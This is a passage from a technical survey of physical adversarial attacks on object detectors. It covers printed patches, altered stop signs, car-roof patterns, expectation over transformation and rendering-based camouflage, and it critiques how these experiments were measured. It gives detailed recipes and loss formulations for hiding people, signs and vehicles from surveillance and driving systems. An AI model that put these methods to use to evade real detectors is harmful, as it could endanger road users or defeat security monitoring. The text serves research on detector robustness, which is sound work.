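| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The one-step attack survives best, and the most refined attack survives worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods make subtle, interdependent adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed. Their second test supports this. They kept only images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence before printing, which should be the strongest attacks, yet the destruction rate of the ordinary iterative method at 8/255 rose from 52.1% to 64.7%. Each figure comes from about 100 images and one classifier, so small differences mean little. The strongest per-image attacks on detectors are also iterative, so they are probably fragile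 too.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied distortions digitally, one at a time, to attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterative attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of iterative attacks. Mild blur undid far fewer in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). At the same budget, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel undid 8% of iterative attacks on a classifier, and one of 1.25 pixels undid 23%.

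The evidence on compression comes mostly from other kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes an attack on a Faster R-CNN face detector that survived high-quality JPEG compression but largely failed at very low quality. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) covers models that try to recognise AI-generated pictures. With perturbation budgets of 2 to 8 levels, light compression weakened the attacks only slightly, and the models still misclassified most of the distorted fakes. The attack in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) suppresses fine detail during optimisation and stayed effective even at JPEG quality 50. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to object detectors.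 But JPEG discards fine detail first regardless of the model, so an attacker can counter it with coarser structure.

Amplitude is thus mainly an engineering problem, apart from a hard limit on the detail a camera can record. The roof decal had 256 design elements across its 2 metres, which fell on 36 image pixels, so each pixel averaged about seven elements in each direction. Optimisation cannot recover detail that the sensor has averaged away, so the attacker can only avoid depending on it.

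### Alignment

In a simple example, a detector's score depends on a row of pixels whose weights alternate between +1 and −1. The perturbation that raises the score most alternates in the same way (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε), so every product of weight and change equals +ε. If the pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, every product becomes −ε and the perturbation lowers the score instead. If the camera moves back until each pixel averages two neighbours, the changes cancel. If the weights and the pattern changed sign only every ten pixels, a one-pixel shift would reduce the effect by only a fifth.

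Real perturbations mix fine and coarse structure, and experiments suggest that the fine part matters a great deal. Luo and colleagues cropped attacked photographs to the object and resized them. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right answer for 78.4% of clean images, 0.5% of attacked images, and 78.0% of attacked images after the crop. The network could still recognize a shifted and enlarged object because it had been trained on objects at many positions and scales, but the perturbation lost nearly all its effect. The near-total recovery overstates how much the crop weakened the attack, because these were the smallest perturbations that caused an error, so even slight weakening could make them fail. A better measure is how much larger they had to be to work after the crop, which was about five times for one attack method and five to eight times for another.

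Small rotations can have the same effect. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes adversarial images that stopped working after a one-degree rotation in either direction. In an image 224 pixels wide, this rotation about the centre moves the pixels at the middle of each side by only about two pixels.

The clearest result for detectors comes from Lu, Sibai and Fabry. Their faint single-image perturbations hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in all ten images. When they halved the resolution of the attacked images and then restored it, the detector found the sign in all ten.

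Distance has a similar effect on printed images. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, perturbed pictures of stop signs to attack a YOLO detector, using a budget of 51/255, over six times the usual one. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them. Photographing the prints undid 32% of the iterative attacks at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. At the longer distance, the detector found 27% of the attacked signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had practically no effect. When the team drove towards larger prints fixed to a real stop sign, the detector misclassified one perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest.

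They acknowledge that their attack could have been stronger, because it pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero instead of concentrating on the stop sign's score. Greater distance doesn't always weaken an attack. Perturbations designed against a traffic-sign classifier were coarser, and photographing them undid 70% of the one-step attacks at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to work best at a particular apparent size.

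Even a perfectly still camera would not remove the problem, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017). Detectors place their boxes inexactly, so a pattern on the sign can fall at different positions relative to the box the detector classifies. Lu, Sibai and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector. By the end of that year, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had used stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO in almost all frames of a video, in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017). They had to simulate a wider range of physical conditions than for a classifier, and they warned that a pattern not optimised for different positions in the frame would probably fail once the object moved.

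The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents as optimisation over a chosen range of transformations. For a linear score, the best pattern follows the weights after they are mapped back onto the object's surface and averaged over all the views. Where a weight changes sign between views, the average is close to zero. Mostly coarse structure remains, and it changes the score less per unit of contrast, so the pattern needs more contrast.

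Lu, Sibai and Fabry measured this trade-off on a face detector. They optimised a faint pattern over 60 views of one face, and the detector missed the face in all 60. It still found the face in 16 of 20 views from a new video. With a much stronger pattern, it found the face in only one of those 20 views. Optimising a perturbation to withstand random noise may also help. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that such perturbations survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better, although those tests used classifiers. Alignment is therefore also an engineering problem, but the known solutions make the perturbation either more visible or less closely fitted to a single image.

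### No gradients from printers and cameras

To improve a printed pattern by gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how the loss depends on the image and how the image depends on the pattern, which the chain rule multiplies together. A white-box attacker can compute the first exactly from the detector, but can't backpropagate through paper, light, lenses and sensors to compute the second. Measuring it directly would be slow. Changing one colour value at a time in a pattern of 640 by 480 pixels would take 921,600 photographs, or eight and a half hours at 30 frames a second, and sensor noise would hide most of the individual effects.

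A simulation can replace the missing stage. Shrestha and colleagues built a differentiable simulation of the limited set of inks, the reflectance of the material, gloss and changing illumination. They drew a new random version at every step so that the design would not depend on one set of conditions. The resulting gradient is only as accurate as the simulation. In their physical test, with decals on die-cast model vehicles, no attack succeeded, but the test was too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%.

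Attackers can also include the physical equipment in the optimisation loop. Biton and colleagues first made patches digitally for five objects, using standard software settings. Pasting the patches into the images lowered the average confidence of two detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printing them on an industrial printer and photographing the objects from half a metre away lowered it only to 0.90. With one patch on a potted plant, YOLOv3's confidence was 0.25 digitally and 0.87 in print, higher than the 0.81 without a patch. The team then replaced the printer with a projector that casts a patch onto the object, and their system photographs the result, updates the patch and repeats. In one demonstration, a printed patch left a detector's confidence in a cup at 1.0, while the patch learned by projection hid the cup from the detector.

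Biton and colleagues conclude that learning must take place in the physical domain to ensure success. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the printed patches might have worked with a better simulation of printing. It does show that engineering can work around the missing gradients, at least when the target stays still, has a suitable surface and is in the projector's line of sight. The projected patches also changed the image more than the printed ones did, so this method doesn't keep the perturbation faint either.

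### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a detector's score for an object is a weighted sum of all the colour values in the frame, with weights w. A perturbation that moves every value by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the score by

shift = ε · Σ|w|

Now let the attacker control only the object's surface, which carries a share p of the sum Σ|w|, and let a share ρ of the pattern's effect survive misalignment. The shift becomes

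shift = ε · p · ρ · Σ|w|

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the product pρ is 0.01. To move the score as far as the full-frame attack did, the attacker must raise the budget a hundredfold, from 0.031 to 3.1. This is impossible because pixel values run only from 0 to 1. If the attacker designs the pattern so that ρ is close to 1, the budget has to grow only twentyfold, to about 0.62. A change of that size fits within the range but is plainly visible. It also requires a surface with suitable starting colours, since a mid-grey can change by at most 0.5.

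The value ρ = 0.2 has some basis in experiment. Luo and colleagues found that perturbations had to be five to eight times as large to work after a crop or shift, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.12 and 0.2. The value of p is more uncertain. When the attacker wants to affect only the object carrying the pattern, the experiments with masked perturbations suggest p can be much larger than the object's share of the frame. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the required budget would be 0.31.

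The example also assumes that the attacker needs the full original shift. Attacks on stored images are often stronger than necessary. The attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues, for example, still outperformed basic AFOG with a quarter of the usual budget. If a quarter of the shift were enough here too, the required budgets of 3.1 and 0.62 would fall to about 0.78 and 0.16. The first would then fit within the pixel range, though it would mean repainting the surface in near-extreme colours. The attack in the example is therefore impossible only under some choices of numbers, but it needs a visible pattern under a wider range of them.

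### Where real detectors depart from the linear case

A linear model approximates the score well only for small changes. Luo and colleagues tested this by drawing a straight line between a classifier's score on the clean image and its score at twice the smallest successful perturbation. Scores between those points stayed close to the line. For larger perturbations the score changed more slowly, because more of the network's rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, had switched off. Multiplying the budget by 20 or 100 goes far beyond the range they tested, and if the score flattens there, the attacker needs even more contrast than the linear calculation suggests.

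The weights also change with the image. A network of such units divides the space of possible images into a vast number of small regions, each with its own set of weights. Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that optimisation with large steps often stalled, which they attribute to this division, so they used hundreds or thousands of steps of one brightness level each. When a camera moves, the pattern shifts in the image and the detector also applies different weights to it. Even within a single frame, each candidate box has its own weights.

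Other departures may help the attacker. Lu, Sibai and Fabry repeated their test of halving and restoring the resolution on three strong patterns optimised for many views. Faster R-CNN's detections rose only from 1 to 8 out of 110 for the first pattern and from 10 to 18 out of 110 for the second, and stayed at 1 out of 40 for the third. The researchers suggest that faint perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, whereas strong patterns work because the network recognises them as visual features, much as it recognises parts of real objects. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a well-chosen design might need less contrast than the linear sum predicts.

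## Experiments with printed patterns: one design for many views

Researchers have printed and filmed patterns that hide stop signs, people and cars from detectors. All of these patterns are visible, and each has to work from many viewpoints. The approach developed amid a dispute in 2017 over whether any printed pattern could fool a detector.

### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Earlier that year, Evtimov and colleagues had altered stop signs with printed posters and stickers, and two road-sign classifiers misread the signs from many distances and angles. Lu and colleagues ran the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues did not report frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need a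 significance test.

They explain that Evtimov and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign and shrank the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before giving it to the classifiers. An accurate crop removes most of the effects of distance and viewing angle, so the test showed little about whether the pattern could withstand them. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern has to withstand shifts in position as well. Each of the detector's predictions also uses more pixels (at least 64 by 64 in the version of YOLO they describe) and takes in the sign's surroundings, which the crop removed.

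Lu and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that harmful images must fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, because detectors do well on ordinary test images. A pattern that works across a range of distances and angles needs a continuous set of harmful images, one for every view, and it is unclear why a network's errors would line up with changes of viewpoint in this way. Training on many views of each object might produce such an arrangement, but Lu and colleagues thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the variation. They thought a pattern that fooled a detector only occasionally, from the right spot, was more likely to exist than a robust one, though they didn't claim that robust patterns were impossible.

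Their experiment can't show whether the signs failed because the detectors had to find them. Evtimov and colleagues had designed the signs against two small classifiers, and the detectors also differed from these in architecture and training data. The same signs might have failed against an unfamiliar classifier too. A proper test required patterns designed with a detector's own gradients.

### Optimising for the average view

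*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* had already introduced a suitable method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in July 2017 and used it to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. Lu and colleagues knew of an early demonstration in which a classifier mislabelled a picture of a cat at many scales and orientations, but they objected that the picture had visible artefacts.

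For a detector, EOT looks for the pattern p that solves

p* = argmin over p of E[ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ]

Here x is a random background photograph, and t is a random transformation that places the pattern in the photograph at some size, angle and brightness. The detector f processes the result, and the loss L measures how far its output is from y′, the output the attacker wants. E is the average over photographs and transformations. In practice, the attacker draws a few new pairs of photograph and transformation at each step, passes the gradient back through each transformation to the pattern, and averages the results.

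Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from one viewpoint and 0.9 from three others, while a second pattern has a loss of 0.4 from all four. EOT minimizes the average loss, so it selects the second pattern, which averages 0.4, over the first, which averages 0.7. A per-image attack on the first viewpoint would select the first pattern because its loss there is much lower.

EOT also offers a way around the theoretical puzzle, because the network's errors don't have to persist across changes of viewpoint in general. The optimisation searches for the particular patterns for which they do. But it doesn't select for robustness to changes that the attacker left out of t, and several experiments failed under those changes.

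### Stop signs that fooled detectors

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN, attacking the class scores of all its region proposals together. The step that discards overlapping proposals has no useful gradient, so they ran it first, treated the surviving proposals as fixed and optimised the pattern against those. Another loss term, with weight c, penalised differences from an ordinary stop sign. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the white letters.

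Chen and colleagues made three strong designs. One was meant to make the detector report a person, another a sports ball, and the third any wrong answer. Indoors, they photographed each printed sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The detector reported a person in 13 of the 15 photographs of the "person" sign. All three designs failed at 60 degrees. The team attributes this to leaving changes of viewing angle out of the optimisation.

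They then drove towards the signs across a car park from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 miles an hour, with a phone filming through the windscreen. A real stop sign stood beside each printed one. The detector found the real sign in all 1,217 frames of the three videos and recognised the altered signs as stop signs in only one. But it gave the intended wrong label in fewer than half of the frames, reporting a person in 190 of 405 and a sports ball in 161 of 445. In nearly all the others, it found nothing where the altered sign stood.

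Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLOv2 at about the same time in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLOv2 predicts five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, and the attack's loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of the 1,805 boxes. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original position in the image, so they randomly placed and rotated the sign in each round of optimisation. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet away and filming until the sign left the picture.

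| Test | Pattern | Images | Sign missed or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, indoors | "Person" | 15 | 93% |
| | "Sports ball" | 15 | 93% |
| | Any wrong answer | 15 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, from a car | "Person" | 405 | 99.8% |
| | "Sports ball" | 445 | 100% |
| | Any wrong answer | 367 | 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, indoors | Poster | 236 | 85.6% |
| | Stickers | 247 | 85.0% |
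| Eykholt and colleagues, outdoors | Poster | 215 | 72.5% |
| | Stickers | 230 | 63.5% |

These experiments refuted the suggestion that a pattern could fool a detector only occasionally, but their results are less precise than the percentages suggest. Chen and colleagues compared printed signs with a purchased metal sign, not with a clean printed copy, so the ink and paper may have contributed to the effect. Eykholt and colleagues counted every frame without a detected stop sign as a success but did not report how often the detector missed an unaltered sign, which also happens at times. They found that the stickers worked especially badly when part of the sign was out of the frame, presumably because one of the two stickers was also out of the frame. Both studies scored detections frame by frame, which does not show how a vehicle would respond to such signs.

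### The objective behind most printed patches

Every stop sign has the same shape and colours, whereas people differ in build, clothing and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square patch, about 40 centimetres across, that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current patch onto each person it found, and adjusted the patch to minimise

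L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. The optimisation runs for many rounds, and each round tries to lower only the score that is highest at that point. If another box then scores highest, the next round attacks that box instead.

L_nps penalises colours that a printer can't produce. It adds up the distance from each pixel of the patch to the nearest colour in a set of printable ones. L_tv, the total variation, penalises roughness. If a grey pixel differs from one neighbour by 0.3 and from the other by 0.4, it contributes √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, while a pixel in a flat area contributes nothing. The weights α and β set how much attacking strength the designer gives up for a pattern that survives printing and filming. During optimisation, Thys and colleagues also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness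 and contrast.

At a fixed confidence threshold, the detector found 26.46% of people when a patch designed to lower the objectness score was pasted onto them, compared with 87.14% with a patch of random noise. Without a patch, the figure was 100% by definition, because the detector's own detections served as the correct answers. So covering part of the body accounted for about 13 of the 74 percentage points lost, and the design of the pattern accounted for the rest. Attacking the "person" score instead of objectness left 77.58% detected. When the loss multiplied the two scores, one patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear.

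All these figures come from digitally pasted patches. Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right place, but they didn't count detections.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) still start from this objective in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, and still attack YOLOv2 so that they can compare their results with older ones. Neighbouring colours in a patch blend as the camera moves away, and they argue that a roughness penalty is a crude remedy because it softens the pattern into gradients without creating large, distinct shapes. Their method groups the patch's pixels into areas of uniform colour with sharp borders, and optimises both the borders and the colours. Fewer, larger areas hold up better at a distance but leave less freedom to attack the detector.

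### What a single design gives up

A printed pattern is more visible than a per-image attack, covers only part of the frame and must work across many views instead of being fitted to one image. Chen and colleagues' stop-sign experiments give some idea of how much making a pattern fainter weakens it. When they doubled c to make the "person" sign fainter, the detector reported a person in 2 of 15 photographs instead of 13. Faintness may account for only part of this drop, because they used different printers for the strong and faint designs.

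The printed patterns affected a smaller area in this test than a digital attack can. AFOG-V, which alters stored images, suppresses detections across a whole picture, but the detector still found the real stop sign next to the altered ones in every frame.

The best evidence that a shared patch works less well than one fitted to a single target comes from a simulation. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) drew patches onto photographs of real road signs, using either one patch for each type of sign or a new patch for each individual sign. Against a Faster R-CNN hardened by training on attacked images, the shared patches succeeded on 5.1% of signs and the individual ones on 16.0%. The rates were 17.7% and 28.2% on a hardened YOLOF, another convolutional detector, and 0.1% and 2.7% on DINO, a transformer. They report no such comparison for ordinary detectors, where the gaps might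 be different.

A printed pattern must work from many views, but the attacker can finish designing it before the camera sees the scene, so the timing problem disappears. Adversarial camouflage, which covers a whole three-dimensional object, involves the same trade-off.

### Cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, seem to show that the best design in software can be the wrong one in print. They used the loss of Thys and colleagues to attack a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from overhead, and compared three arrangements: a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof; three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide; and two such strips along its sides. In software the three strips did best, lowering objectness by 85.51% on average, compared with 72.59%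 for the roof patch, but in print the roof patch did better.

The printed results are older than Woo and Lee's paper. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own study, but their results table cites Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and all eleven scores and both frame totals match that paper. Du and colleagues put patterns on or around a grey, a white and a blue car. They filmed 5,225 frames of a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and 2,126 frames of a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Woo and Lee's digital experiments appear to be new, and they largely confirm the earlier ones, in which the reductions on the same street were 81.4% for the strips and 71.2% for the roof patch.

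Woo and Lee's digital results also include mAP, which Du and colleagues put in a supplement. The table shows both measures on the street images. "Weather" means the optimisation also simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light.

| Position | Pattern | mAP | Objectness reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 56.22 | |
| Roof | Random | 20.01 | 29.06% |
| | Optimised | 5.98 | 72.59% |
| | Optimised, weather | 4.10 | 53.76% |
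| Around the car | Random | 27.28 | 20.65% |
| | Optimised | 7.46 | 85.51% |
| | Optimised, weather | 4.93 | 79.37% |
| Two sides | Random | 39.65 | 15.66% |
| | Optimised | 10.85 | 67.43% |
| | Optimised, weather | 5.54 | 66.46% |

A random pattern on the roof lowers mAP by 36 points, and optimising the pattern lowers it by another 14. Woo and Lee conclude that the drop comes mainly from the optimised patterns rather than from covering part of the scene. The objectness results support this conclusion, since the random roof patch achieves only 40% of the optimised patch's reduction, but the roof mAP results are evidence against it, since the random pattern accounts for most of the drop.

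The two measures also give opposite results on whether simulating weather during optimisation strengthens the attack. Woo and Lee report that it doesn't help and may do harm, and objectness does fall less with it in every arrangement. But mAP falls further with it in every arrangement, which indicates a stronger attack. Both patterns persist when the test images also contain simulated weather.

Whether the strips work best in software depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof patch is slightly better in software, as it was in print, so the ranking no longer reverses between the two.

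Objectness and mAP can diverge because mAP depends on how the boxes rank by score. A patch that halved every score would lower objectness by 50% without changing the ranking, so mAP would change only if some boxes fell below the detector's cut-off. A patch that barely affected most cars but pushed the scores of a few below those of false detections would lower mAP while hardly changing average objectness. Woo and Lee prefer objectness because the patch's loss minimises it. It is therefore a good way to check the optimisation, but it doesn't reliably show how many cars the detector misses.

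The digital and printed results are also hard to compare because the two tests use different formulas. The digital score averages the percentage reduction in objectness across detected cars. The printed score divides the average objectness with the patch by the average without it. Suppose a patch lowers one car's objectness from 1.0 to 0.8 and another's from 0.5 to 0.1. The digital formula gives a reduction of 50% (the average of 20% and 80%), while the printed one gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, a reduction of 40%. Woo and Lee had a reason to switch formulas, since nobody can film exactly the same frame with and without a patch, but the printed formula could also be applied to the digital images.

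With that caution, the printed roof patches on the street left between 0.197 and 0.343 of the original objectness, an average reduction of about 73%, so printing barely weakened them. The strips left 0.429 on the grey car and 0.748 on the white one. Du and colleagues filmed the strips only around parked cars in sunlight, and in the same conditions the roof patch left 0.251 and 0.285. The evidence that the roof patch works better therefore comes from only two cars in one kind of light. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips are more sensitive to small placement errors and changes of viewpoint, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This fits the results of other experiments on alignment, but nobody tested it here.

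With the printed patch on its roof, the blue car in the car park kept 0.208 of its original objectness score, the grey car 0.509 and the white car 0.746. The blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so the effects of colour and light are impossible to separate. In Du and colleagues' digital test of this scene, a random patch lowered objectness by 51%, leaving about 0.49. The printed patches on the grey and white cars did no better than this digital random patch. Du and colleagues report no test of a printed random patch, so how much the design itself contributed in the car park is unknown.

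The frame totals make the evidence look larger than it is. At 25 frames a second, 5,225 frames are about three and a half minutes of video, and only 21 seconds of it show the street without patches. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the number of cars and conditions is a better measure of sample size than the number of frames.

Woo and Lee's most useful new result may be that a moderate roughness penalty made the weather-trained strips most effective. Objectness fell by about 80% with that penalty, but by only 33% with none and 47% with a very strong one. They attribute the 33% figure to a rough patch lacking the structure for stable physical use, but this was a digital test. A more likely reason is that the program shrinks the pattern to fit a small car in the image, which averages away its fine detail just as distance from a real camera would.

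### Two benchmarks: APRICOT and REAP

Tests on a few cars or signs can't show how often printed patterns work in general. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches designed with EOT against three detectors and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs in public places. The patches were meant to make a detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers counted a success when a detection overlapped the patch and wasn't much larger than it. The table gives the share of images with a success on the detector each patch was designed against.

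| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing may not be the only cause of this drop, because the pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the image and the printed ones usually about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues also give results by size. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 7% of the pasted cases and 15% of the printed ones. For the other two detectors, all the figures were 5% or less. Size therefore seems to explain most of the gap for intended objects. For detections of any object, a large gap remained among the small patches (80% for pasted and 41% for printed with Faster R-CNN), but the printed patches in this group were still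 smaller than the pasted ones.

The figures for "any object" have another weakness. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so a brightly coloured square or disc might fool them without any optimisation. Braunegg and colleagues didn't photograph random patterns of the same shapes to test this.

*REAP* instead used real scenes and simulated patches. Hingun and colleagues labelled 14,651 road signs in street photographs and worked out how a patch on each sign would look at that angle and in that light. They generated most patches from a handful of photographs per type of sign, so an attacker with more data might do better. A patch 10 inches square raised the share of signs that the detector missed from 4.3% to 15.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 33.7% for YOLOF and from 14.1% to 32.0% for DINO. With two patches of 10 by 20 inches, about the area used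 in earlier stop-sign attacks, the detectors missed between 50% and 73% of the signs.

They then tested patches both on the real signs and on drawn signs pasted at random into photographs, the usual shortcut. Earlier work had not compared the two. The tests used a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign. Without patches, the detectors missed almost the same share of drawn and real signs, about 20% of each for Faster R-CNN. With the small patch, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs but only 39.2% of the real ones. The largest gap for any detector was about 60 percentage points. Success on drawn signs also didn't predict which types of real sign would be easiest to attack, so a researcher can't estimate results on real signs by simply scaling down those on drawn signs.

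Lighting explains part of the overestimate, because a patch at full digital contrast is stronger than one printed on a sign in shade. When Hingun and colleagues did not match the patch's brightness and contrast to the sign, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues did check their simulation against real images, contrary to Nguyen and colleagues' survey. They photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, and used the photos to choose the most accurate ways of simulating position and colour. However, they didn't report whether a detector responds the same way to the simulated and printed patches, which is what matters for an attack.

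### Physical tests since 2025

Many new attacks are still reported with detailed digital results and only a brief physical demonstration. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports mAP for seven detectors on two image sets and presents the physical attack as a demonstration. In one of the two physical experiments in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, the researchers printed whole images with the patch already in them and photographed the prints. This tests the effects of printing and photographing, but the patch stays in place on the object and both lie on the same flat sheet, so the test omits the changes in angle and light that weaken patches on real objects.

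*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) made the tests more systematic by photographing 30 kinds of patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from angles across a half-circle and at five levels of light. It used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light. In these photographs, a defence that had done well on digital images fell behind many others. It tended to mistake people for patches.

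Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen instead of paper and used life-size cardboard figures instead of people. Every patch appears in the same place on a figure in the same pose, and switching designs needs no reprinting. This repeatability makes small differences between patches measurable. However, the test doesn't measure how well a pattern survives printing, and because a screen gives off its own light, a patch on it doesn't darken in shade as paper does.

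*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests a fixed patch from viewpoints that nobody photographed. It reconstructs a real scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, attaches a patch to a surface in it and draws the scene from new positions. It reports the set of distances and angles at which the attack works, called the operational envelope, rather than a single success rate. In tests on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that succeeded from the viewpoint they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range around it. Using EOT with realistic changes of geometry widened the range, while the penalties for roughness and unprintable colours had little effect on it.

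To check the method, Yuan and Zhang took matching photographs of physical patches in seven scenes. The overall success rate in the reconstructions agreed with the rate in the photographs to 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for the older method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into an image. These are aggregate figures, so errors at individual viewpoints may partly cancel out. The results for close, slanted views are more informative, because pasting predicted a high success rate there but the physical patch almost never worked.

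### What a fair paired test needs

None of these experiments cleanly measures how much of its effect a pattern loses when it is printed and placed in a real scene. The most direct design would use three pictures of each scene from the same camera position: one of the bare object, the same picture with the pattern pasted in by software, and a new photograph with the printed pattern in the same place. The pasted and printed patterns would then have the same size, angle and background, unlike in *APRICOT*.

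A random pattern of the same size and similar colours should go through the same steps as a control, both in software and in print. Without it, the tester can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering part of the object. The aerial results suggest the control matters most when the pattern is large compared with the object. In Thys and colleagues' test, random noise accounted for less than a fifth of the lost detections, but on car roofs it accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop in mAP.

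The same formula has to apply to both versions. For an attack meant to hide objects, a natural choice is the success rate that Hingun and colleagues use, which counts only objects that the detector finds without the pattern:

success rate = (objects found without the pattern but missed with it) / (objects found without the pattern)

If a detector finds 80 of 100 bare signs and misses 20 of those 80 once they carry the pattern, the rate is 25%. Counting all missed signs could give as much as 40%, because the count would include any of the other 20 signs that the detector still misses. If the random pattern hides 12 of the 80 signs, its rate is 15%, and subtracting that from 25% leaves 10 percentage points due to the design itself.

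The viewpoints should include some that the designer didn't simulate. Results should be reported separately for each distance and angle, because an average over mostly easy positions can hide a complete failure at 60 degrees. The sample size should be the number of objects, prints and places, not the number of video frames. Hingun and colleagues came close to this design with 44 pairs of photographs. They had the bare sign, the printed patch and a simulated version of the same patch in the same position. The remaining step was to run a detector on all three.

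## Simulation: passing gradients through a rendered scene

A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves round to its side. At 60 degrees off-centre it looks half as wide as from the front, and at 80 degrees only 17% as wide, so its details merge. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) puts the usual working range of flat patterns at about 50 degrees to either side. Adversarial camouflage avoids this problem because part of the pattern faces the camera wherever the camera is. Software can paste a flat patch into a photograph, but a pattern on a car bends round the bodywork, disappears behind it and changes with the light, so designing one requires a model of the object.

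### From the detector's loss to the surface

The usual tool is a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a scene so that gradients can flow from the image back to an object's surface pattern. The object's shape is a mesh of small triangles, and its surface pattern, called the texture, is a flat image wrapped around the mesh. The attacker optimises the colours of the texture's pixels, known as texels.

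*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) describes the steps for a car. For a given camera position, the renderer finds which point of the texture each image pixel shows and reads the colour there. The program pastes the rendered car over a background, runs the detector and computes a loss. Backpropagation carries the gradient to the image's pixels, as in a per-image attack, and then to the texels, the pixels of the texture. If an image pixel mixes four neighbouring texels with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss rises by 2 per unit of that pixel's brightness, the texels receive gradients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

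An ordinary renderer assigns each pixel to one triangle, so a pixel at an edge jumps from one surface's colour to another's as the edge moves, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the jump with a smooth transition in which nearby surfaces each contribute a share of the colour. The smooth transition matters most when the object's shape can change. When only the colours change, each pixel already depends smoothly on its texels, and Liang and colleagues drew their car with ModernGL, an interface to a standard graphics library.

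The attacker looks for the texture T that solves

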